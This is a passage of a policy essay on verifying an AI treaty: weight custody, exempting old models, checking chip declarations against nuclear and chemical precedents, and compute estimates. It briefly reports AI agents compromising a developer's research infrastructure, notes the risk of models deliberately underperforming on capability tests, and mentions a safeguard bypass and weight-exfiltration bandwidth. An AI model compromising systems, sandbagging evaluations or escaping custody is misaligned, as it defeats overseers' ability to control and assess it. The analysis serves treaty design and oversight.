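A government can stop a hosted model much faster than the European timetable suggests. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

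The government was apparently worried about a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

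The episode shows that one order to one company can take a hosted model away from hundreds of millions of people. Other governments could have checked that the service was off by trying to use it. The order would have achieved very little if the weights had been public.

The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that a government can retire a model. Anthropic still had the weights, which is why it could restore the service so quickly. The order restricted access by foreigners, so it didn't require the company's American staff to stop using the models. If a treaty relied on withdrawals like this one, its parties would know that the public had lost access but not whether the developer or its government had also lost it.

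The order's side effects also matter for treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could bar countries outside the agreement from using hosted models. Anthropic's difficulty suggests that developers would first need a reliable way to tell where their users are from, because without one they would have to block everyone.

The legal basis was also uncertain, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that its published opinions since 2009 had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government didn't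 publish it. A government that wanted to carry out a treaty this way would have a stronger legal basis with a law that set out when it could withdraw a model and how the developer could appeal. Anthropic objected to this order but supports giving the government that kind of power.

### Keeping the weights in custody

Secure custody would keep a model's weights in a few guarded facilities and let people use the model only through a monitored service. The developer could still own the model and run the service, while inspectors checked the hardware, the people with access and the data leaving the building. For hosted models, this would mostly add outside supervision to what developers already do.

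Limiting outgoing data is a simple way to protect a model's weights, because they are far larger than the answers sent to users. If an unreleased model has a few hundred users, the facility might need only 10 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, and a thief would need 81 days to send out a file the size of Llama 3.1-405B. A popular service that sends 100 million answers a day, at 4 kilobytes each, produces 400 gigabytes of daily traffic, and a thief could hide the same file in a few days' traffic. Public services would therefore need other defences, such as chips that keep the weights encrypted except during computation, which Gomes lists as a protection against copying.

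OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments from 7 August, after seeing early signs of dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing capacity assigned to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Restricting one model therefore did little to reduce the total amount of training. A treaty that put only the best models in custody could have the same result unless it also limited how the freed chips could be used.

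The company had already shut down part of its training system in July, after discovering that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. Custody rules copied from those for nuclear materials would guard against thieves and dishonest owners, but rules for AI models would also have to guard against the models themselves.

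Custody is worth having because it makes later theft harder and lets inspectors check the running model against its declared hash. But it can't undo earlier copying. A government that expected a treaty could store a copy of its best model elsewhere a year in advance.

### Whether running old models is still safe to exempt

The case for letting people run old models freely depends on what those models can do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that ordinary use would do little to speed up superintelligence. They added that a treaty would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, or could substantially automate AI development.

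By late 2026, AI models were doing a significant part of the research at OpenAI, a leading developer. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work.

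A second set of figures followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. Its researchers set priorities and decide which results to pursue. In the first half of the year, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

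The August 2025 judgement was about weaker models and no longer holds for the best ones, though these figures don't show that AI can develop better AI alone. If a treaty took effect today, every model behind the 2026 figures would count as an old model, and its owner could keep running it under the MIRI draft.

A treaty would make these agents less useful to a violator than they are to OpenAI. At OpenAI, their work feeds into large experiments and training runs, which the draft would forbid. OpenAI also says computing power is a limit on progress. The draft would ban most research on better training methods too, whether people or agents did it.

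Small experiments would still be possible, however. A test that uses $10^{20}$ FLOP takes less than two hours on 16 H100s, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could run nearly a hundred a week. AI agents also make the research ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and propose relying on interviews, employment checks and whistleblowers to find out what they are doing. A secret project that gave much of its work to agents would need fewer people, so there would be fewer who might report it.

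Exempting all already-trained models is too generous in late 2026, but shutting them all down would be far more disruptive than the risk justifies. Drafters could divide the models by release date. Models released by August 2025 are roughly the ones Scher and colleagues had in mind, and people could keep using them without new controls. Owners of later models could run them only at monitored facilities, through a service that blocks or reports research on more capable AI. Where inspectors couldn't check this, owners would have to switch the chips off. A test of each model's ability to do AI research would be more precise than a date, but developers would have an incentive to make their models perform badly on it.

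Inspectors could start with the heaviest users. In August OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents' work a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Few ordinary customers spend that much. Large software companies do, and their work can look much like AI research, so inspectors would sometimes have to read a customer's work to tell the difference. A cheat could also spread the work over many accounts. Developers already watch for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that they catch every attempt. A developer's internal use would need the closest attention, because its staff have the best models and know how to improve them.

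Custody and inspection would not work for open-weight models on small clusters. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do substantial AI research, governments can no longer put the model into custody, and inspectors will see only the copies that run on monitored chips. Limits on publishing such weights are therefore more urgent than limits on hosted models, which governments can still impose later. The publishing limits would have to apply from the day the treaty is signed at the latest, because a developer could otherwise publish its best model before the treaty is ratified.

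## Can a first declaration of holdings be checked?

Monitoring, retirement and custody all start from a government's own declaration of what it holds. Inspectors have to establish that the declaration is correct, meaning everything listed exists in the place and quantity stated, and complete, meaning nothing that should be listed is missing.

Correctness is much easier to check than completeness, because inspectors can work from the list. Suppose a government has secretly removed 1,000 registered chips and inspectors check a random 1% of the register. By the sampling formula given earlier, they have a better than 99.99% chance of noticing. Now suppose the same 1,000 chips never appeared on the register and sit together in one of 10,000 buildings that could hold them. If inspectors visit a random 1% of the buildings, they have a 1% chance of finding the chips, and they can't be sure they have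 thought of every building. Evidence of completeness is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from production records, physical traces, intelligence, and how a government reacts when inspectors ask to see something it didn't list.

### The initial report in nuclear inspections

Non-nuclear members of the NPT sign inspection agreements based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which inspectors call INFCIRC/153. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, a state must send the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspectors weigh, count and sample what the state has reported, and compare the results with the accounting and operating records that each plant has to keep. From then on they balance the books:

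$$\text{missing} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{measured closing stock}$$

Nuclear material accounting detects material that disappears after a state's initial report. But if the state leaves 10 kilograms out of that report, its books can still balance for decades. A chip register would likewise miss chips left out of the first declaration.

For almost twenty years the IAEA concentrated on whether declarations were correct. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear programme alongside its declared plants. Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector at the time, recalled the change in thinking in an interview with PNNL, an American national laboratory: "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go."

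### South Africa's production records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed its inspection agreement that September. Four days later, the IAEA's member states asked for a check on whether South Africa's inventory was complete. The country's initial report listed hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which Kelley (2020) describes as the first official sign of a weapons programme. The government didn't explain what the uranium had been for. It had built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh, then dismantled them, melted the uranium into ingots and put the ingots in a safe.

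Inspectors could weigh the ingots. To find out whether there had been more, they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country's pilot enrichment plant could have made. Such a plant divides natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the product $P$ follows from the feed $F$ and the share of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste ($x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$):

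$$P = F \times \frac{x_F - x_W}{x_P - x_W}$$

Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, into a product that is 90% uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.40% uranium-235, the plant made 347 kilograms of product. If the waste contains 0.35%, it made 403 kilograms. The extra 56 kilograms contain about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, twice the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. An estimate based on totals alone was therefore too rough, and inspectors needed detailed records of how the plant had run.

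*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three of the IAEA officials involved, describes how the agency checked South Africa's declaration. The team compared it with operating and accounting records from the period and analysed the nuclear material itself. According to the paper, this required a lot of help from the South African authorities, who had to give inspectors access to closed plants and old operating archives. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted that the country had built nuclear bombs, and the IAEA added weapons experts to the team.

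The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that by September 1993 the IAEA could conclude that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. Inspectors were still checking the low-enriched uranium at that point. Inspections had begun in November 1991, so the check on highly enriched uranium took almost two years, even though the country had only one such plant and a helpful government.

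South Africa's declaration of its nuclear material held up under inspection, even though the government hid the material's history for most of the time inspectors were checking it. A government could likewise declare all its AI chips honestly without admitting what it had trained on them.

### North Korea's waste samples

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the government submitted its initial report on 4 May. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods in 1990.

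Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves radioactive waste, and the plutonium and waste from one operation should match. The plutonium and waste in the IAEA's samples did not. According to an account published by the United Nations, the IAEA's analyses pointed to several operations, and therefore to more plutonium than the government had reported. The samples could not show whether the unreported amount was grams or kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as potentially enough for a bomb, so the discrepancy could have been trivial or very serious.

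Mistakes in initial reports are common, and the IAEA said at the time that inspectors normally clear them up by looking more closely. Inspectors asked North Korea for more information and for access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, but it refused. When the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea responded within weeks by announcing that it would leave the NPT. Almost ten years later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* still described the agency as unable to verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

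Inspectors had therefore needed only a few months to establish that the declaration was wrong. They never found out by how much.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. Inspectors confirmed that all 27 production facilities it declared had been destroyed, along with all the declared chemicals that other countries had shipped out in 2014.

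Bashar al-Assad's government amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). A long series of amendments, each following questions from inspectors, suggests that a government is admitting only what it can no longer deny. Amendments can also be a sign of good faith, since an honest government may find things it forgot to declare.

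After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began opening suspected sites and handing over documents on the old programme, as the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* describes. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that over 100 more may have been involved. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of these by May 2026. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the 2013 attack.

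In that report, dated 24 May 2026, the OPCW said the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Inspectors had resolved seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that Syria had added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and that inspectors had confirmed their destruction in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Finds are continuing, and in early November a team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

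Even a cooperative government may not control everything on its territory. After Syria reported a site near Aleppo to the OPCW, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from it, and the army opened an investigation.

### Why only South Africa's declaration held up

South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted the IAEA to confirm it, while North Korea and Assad's Syria still had something to hide. Each government's willingness to be inspected explains most of the difference in results, and no treaty can create that willingness. The inspectors in North Korea had good laboratories and strong physical evidence, but without access to the sites and records they could not work out how much material a discrepancy represented. In Syria, access improved only when the government changed.

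Drafters can still give inspectors the right to visit sites that a government has not declared, and treat a refusal of access more seriously than an error in the declaration. They can also require companies to keep purchase, shipping and scrapping records from the day the agreement is signed, since inspectors could reconstruct little about past holdings if those records were destroyed.

Chips are harder to check than nuclear material in one respect, because a training run leaves no chemical waste like the kind inspectors sampled in North Korea. But chips have better production records. Inspectors in South Africa depended on logs that the country had kept itself, whereas most advanced chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan and contain memory from two or three other companies. Inspectors could compare these firms' records with one another. Each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia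 reported a million H100s but its suppliers had delivered six million stacks for them, inspectors would want to know whether the extra million stacks had gone into another 200,000 chips. For chips that Huawei makes in China, however, Chinese firms hold many of the records that inspectors would use to check China's declaration.

### Searching once, at the start

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being misused, bringing every new chip into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock can't grow. Inspectors then need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, and each chip they find permanently shrinks the hidden stock.

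The argument is sound as long as production tracking works from the first day. If tracking took two years to get working, inspectors would also have to look for the chips made in those two years. The period "at the start" may also last a long time. Inspectors are still finding weapons that Syria should have listed in its first declaration thirteen years ago.

To judge how far a search would get, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on the 20.2 million chips (almost certainly H100-equivalents, as explained earlier) that existed at the end of 2025. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million had other owners, including some known smaller companies.

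If inspectors know only who owns the chips, they still have to ask the owners where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only about 15% of the chips, or 3 million, because it includes only sites that researchers could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. Governments with access to company records should be able to locate a much larger share.

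The size of a hidden cluster matters more. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the time such a cluster would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Data centres worldwide at least this large | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 12 days |
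| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 117 days |

The counts of data centres are based on a 2023 estimate that probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. They also leave out the millions of ordinary commercial buildings that use as much electricity as the smallest cluster in the table.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, which satellites can usually spot. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The smaller a cluster is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building from outside. The MIRI draft requires owners to declare clusters above 16 H100s, which is less than 1/600 of the size at which satellite detection starts to fail.

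These results apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government made a serious effort to hide one, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Informants matter more in this range. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for suspicious projects and people as well as buildings, as they have done to find undeclared nuclear facilities.

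### The bound of a million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips, so a hidden cluster could contain at most about a million.

This is a judgement about how tracing would go and could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. The bound is also for the end of 2025. If the stock has since reached 50 million H100-equivalents, as the recent growth rate implies, and the same 5% were unaccounted for, the bound would be 2.5 million. It also assumes that the 15.7 million traced chips are where their owners would say they are, but a government could arrange for them to be elsewhere.

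The bound offers little reassurance anyway, because a million H100-equivalents in one place could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 17 minutes. One owner is very unlikely to have all the missing chips, but the production figures alone can't rule that out.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the limits of their analysis. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They say little about deliberate concealment and leave out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. The last omission matters because China would find the sales records used to trace 15.7 million chips convincing only if it trusted the companies and governments that supplied them.

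### Smuggled chips

Researchers have tried harder to estimate smuggled chips than any other part of the hidden stock. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range from Scher and colleagues mentioned earlier, 100,000 to 1 million H100s, is a total, not a figure for a single year. Adding either estimate to the million unaccounted-for chips would probably count many smuggled chips twice.

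These ranges are so wide that checking a declaration by subtraction would be hard. If China declared 200,000 smuggled chips, that would fit both estimates, and so would 400,000. At the middle estimate for 2024 alone, the chips could together reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in two hours.

Smuggled chips lack an American record of sale, but the companies using them know where they are, and the Chinese government may know or could find out. The owners could therefore register them quite easily if they were willing to admit to having them, which is a reason to consider an amnesty. If the owners were unwilling, a census based on manufacturers' records would be least reliable for these chips.

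### How much error a treaty can tolerate

Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about what a census would miss. They expect it to reach very high but not perfect coverage. They accept that nobody could prove that no secret government data centres exist, but they expect the unaccounted-for computing capacity to shrink until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

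Aarne and Petrie, like Koopmanschap and Barten, expect inspectors to find most chips and miss some. Aarne and Petrie can tolerate more missed chips because they have a different kind of agreement in mind. They want to govern the most capable models of the day, a standard that moves as technology improves, and don't think a treaty has to defend a fixed limit for ever. In their view, developers with far more computing power will stay ahead of a hidden cluster and can use their better models to build defences against it. For example, a secret project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have 1% of the computing power of a supervised project with a million.

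That reasoning fails if the treaty stops the supervised projects too. Under the MIRI draft, no legal developer may train a new model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a cheater with 10,000 H100-equivalents could overtake all of them in little more than a day. The margin of error therefore depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals, and we can use these to calculate how many hidden chips could break each limit within a year, assuming the chips work together at the speed used earlier.

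| Limit on a training run | Proposal | Hidden H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year | Share of the end-2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 32 | 0.0002% |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 320 | 0.002% |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 32,000 | 0.16% |

Only the dangerous cluster in the last row is large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it. An undetected cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could run for about three years before exceeding a treaty limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP. Under the two stricter limits, inspectors would have to find clusters much too small to detect reliably from outside, so they would depend on records, informants and the owners' honesty.

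Percentages of the total stock can also mislead, because they don't show whether the missing chips are concentrated or scattered. Suppose a census finds 99% of the 20.2 million chips. If the other 202,000 are in one place, they can reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in 58 days. If they are scattered in separate groups of 100, each group would need over 300 years to reach that total, though only 117 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Inspectors with limited time should look for large concentrations first, and a treaty with a high limit could leave most of the small owners until later.

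An agreement can tolerate the most error in the first declaration if it exempts existing chips and regulates only production and sales. An old chip missing from the declaration then breaks no rule, as long as inspectors can still tell it from a new one. If the agreement also limits training, the margins in the table apply to exempt chips as much as to any others.

Destruction leaves the least room for error, because hidden chips matter more as the parties destroy legal ones. A secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.5% as large as the 20.2 million in legal use. Once the parties have destroyed 99% of the legal chips, the same secret stock is about half as large as the legal stock that remains. A party would have good reason to demand more confidence in its rivals' declarations before each new round of destruction, and might refuse to carry out the last one.

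## Do old chips matter less as time passes?

A treaty could tolerate some missing chips if they mattered less over time. New production makes the old stock a smaller part of the total, and old chips eventually fail. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so each surviving chip can do more.

### How fast new production dilutes the old stock

If the world's computing capacity grows by a factor $g$ each year, the chips that existed at the cut-off date make up this share of the total after $t$ years, before any of them fail:

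$$\text{legacy share} = \frac{1}{g^{t}}$$

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that pace, the total stock of computing power would soon grow about as fast. Legacy chips would then make up 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three. Gomes relies on this kind of decline when he argues that a treaty needs to govern only new chips.

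Dilution has slowed, however. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, legacy chips would make up only 2.8% of the total after three years. Li gives the latest annual figure as 2.6-fold in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, at 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work. At that rate, the old chips' share of this capacity would fall to 22% within a year. This is somewhat reassuring for drafters who worry about the mass use of agents, but it has little bearing on secret training runs.

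The treaty could also stop the dilution by capping chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find such caps in two, the MIRI draft and *Building the Pause Button*. The table is based on the assumption that the chip stock grew 2.5-fold in the year before the cut-off date.

| Production after the cut-off date | Legacy share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
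| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 6.4% | 1% |
| Stays at the previous year's level | 63% | 36% | 25% |
| Stops | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Share against absolute number

Scher and colleagues reject the argument that hidden chips matter less as their share of the world's stock shrinks, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". Suppose someone hides 100,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 50 million. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year for three years, the hidden share falls from 0.2% to 0.013%, but the hidden chips can still perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in less than three hours.

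The share does matter if a treaty's purpose is to keep supervised developers far enough ahead to defend against hidden projects, as Aarne and Petrie want. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always be possible. With some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, attacks may be cheap and adequate defences impossible. In other cases defenders might eventually succeed, for example by fixing the flaws in critical software, but attackers may have capable models before the repairs are finished.

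The argument that old chips matter less as their share of all chips shrinks also fails if the treaty stops supervised developers from building better models. In that case, an old cluster that can exceed the limit is as dangerous in a world with a billion chips as in one with 20 million.

### How many chips fail each year

Published studies of AI chips mostly count errors and interrupted jobs, which are a poor guide to how many chips fail permanently, because a chip that has crashed often works again after a restart. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with several generations of Nvidia chips. It projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. A secret project could keep that many spares, which for a cluster of 10,000 chips would be another 500 to 2,000.

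A rough ceiling on losses comes from assuming that every interruption destroyed one chip:

- *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 chips that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best. On this assumption it would lose about 5% of its chips a year.
- Meta's Llama 3 run, with 466 stops in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, would imply a loss of 20% a year.
- An earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, ran on 992 A100s and needed a restart about every 14 hours, which would imply 63% a year.

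Software faults and maintenance also stop training runs, so actual losses were probably much lower, especially in the last case. If a share $f$ of the chips fails permanently each year, a share $(1-f)^t$ remains after $t$ years. A loss of 9% a year, used here only as an illustration, leaves 62% of the chips after five years, while a loss of 2% leaves 90% and a loss of 20% leaves 33%.

Newer chips may not be sturdier. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100. This difference matters less because the Delta study found memory to be over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip's hardware. Failures could also become more common with age, and even the oldest H100s have been in use for only about four years. However, a secret owner could keep chips switched off until needed, which should make them last longer.

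### When a chip stops being worth running

Company accounts contain another estimate of how long chips last. Owners depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over its expected useful life, and a longer assumed life makes each year's profits look better. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of assuming lives that were too long for equipment with a product cycle of two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years and that A100s from 2020 were still busy. At the start of 2025 Amazon had shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half.

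That dispute was about when a chip stops being profitable, which can be years before it breaks. Nvidia's sales shift quickly to newer chips. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But the H100s sold earlier were still in data centres.

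Electricity is the main reason to replace a working chip. Gomes cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. After five years at that rate, a new chip does 5.4 times as much work with the same electricity, so a company with a limited power supply has good reason to switch. But strong demand makes old chips worth keeping. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A cap on chip production would make old chips even more valuable, because owners couldn't easily buy replacements.

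Someone planning a forbidden training run would hardly care about energy efficiency. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs 28 hours to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $22,000. Chips five times as efficient would save about $18,000, which is trivial next to the price of the chips.

Obsolescence could make the problem worse by making old chips affordable to more people. The AI Index figures that Gomes cites also show hardware costs falling by about 30% a year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the same capacity would cost about $84,000 in 2030. A treaty that left old chips alone would therefore need some control over resale, or companies replacing their chips would supply a growing second-hand market.

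### Better algorithms make old chips more powerful

Suppose that 9% of the chips fail each year and that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor $a$ each year. Compared with what the original stock could do, the survivors can do

$$(0.91 \times a)^{t}$$

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of $a = 3$. With that value, the 62% of chips remaining after five years could do about 150 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. If algorithms stopped improving, the remaining chips could do 62% as much as the original stock.

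The threefold estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the large initial training run. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer one. They first put models that had taken different tests on a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training computation $F$ and the quality of its algorithms $b$:

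$$C = k \log F + b$$

If algorithms improve by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b / k}$ times less computation. Epoch AI's summary of the work puts this at about six times less each year. The weak point is $k$, the return on extra computation, because Ho and colleagues estimated it from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several test scores, he tracked the least computation any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold. For example, of two Alibaba Qwen models released seven and a half months apart, the later one took about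 a tenth of the computation and scored higher.

Scher's estimates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. Newer models may also do better partly because developers train them for these tests or let them compute for longer before they answer. The same critic still expected the computation needed for one recent score to fall almost 13-fold in the following year. MIRI's summary of the analysis gives Scher's overall estimate as 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

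Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability after someone has achieved it. Catch-up is the more relevant kind of progress for old chips, since a hidden cluster can be dangerous without being ahead of everyone else. But it depends partly on what the leaders do, because developers copy published methods and train smaller models on the outputs of stronger ones. A treaty that halted frontier development would gradually cut off the supply of new methods and stronger models, though developers could still learn from the models of 2026.

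The next table shows what the surviving chips could do, as a multiple of what the original stock could do at the cut-off date.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 2.7 | 20 | 150 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 5.5 | 160 | 4,900 |
| 20-fold (Scher) | 18 | 6,000 | 2 million |

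Scher's estimate covered only the recent past and the next year, and nobody has good evidence that such a pace could last five years, so the largest numbers are not forecasts. The failure rate hardly matters in any row except the first. Even if 20% of the chips failed each year, sixfold progress would make the remaining chips together almost five times as capable after one year as the whole original stock.

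Recent statements from Anthropic also suggest that threefold is too low. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 old H100s could do that much computation in 116 days. Their owner would also need Anthropic's methods and more chips for experiments.

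### Why old chips may gain less than these rates suggest

Some improvements work well only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP but makes a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP four times as efficient. Developers who measure progress while expanding their training runs will therefore overestimate the gains for someone with a fixed number of chips.

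Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure progress every few months. In another invented example, a yearly gain of a little over threefold falls to 2.5-fold when computation is held constant. But over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about four. He is also describing a leading company whose chips are already connected in huge clusters. A hidden cluster with a few hundred chips would probably lose more of the gain.

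*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the measured progress to a few changes, such as the switch around 2017 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a correction in 2022 to how developers balanced model size against data. Developers can't repeat those changes, but other large gains can arrive without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, so another such discovery could offset years of chip failures at once.

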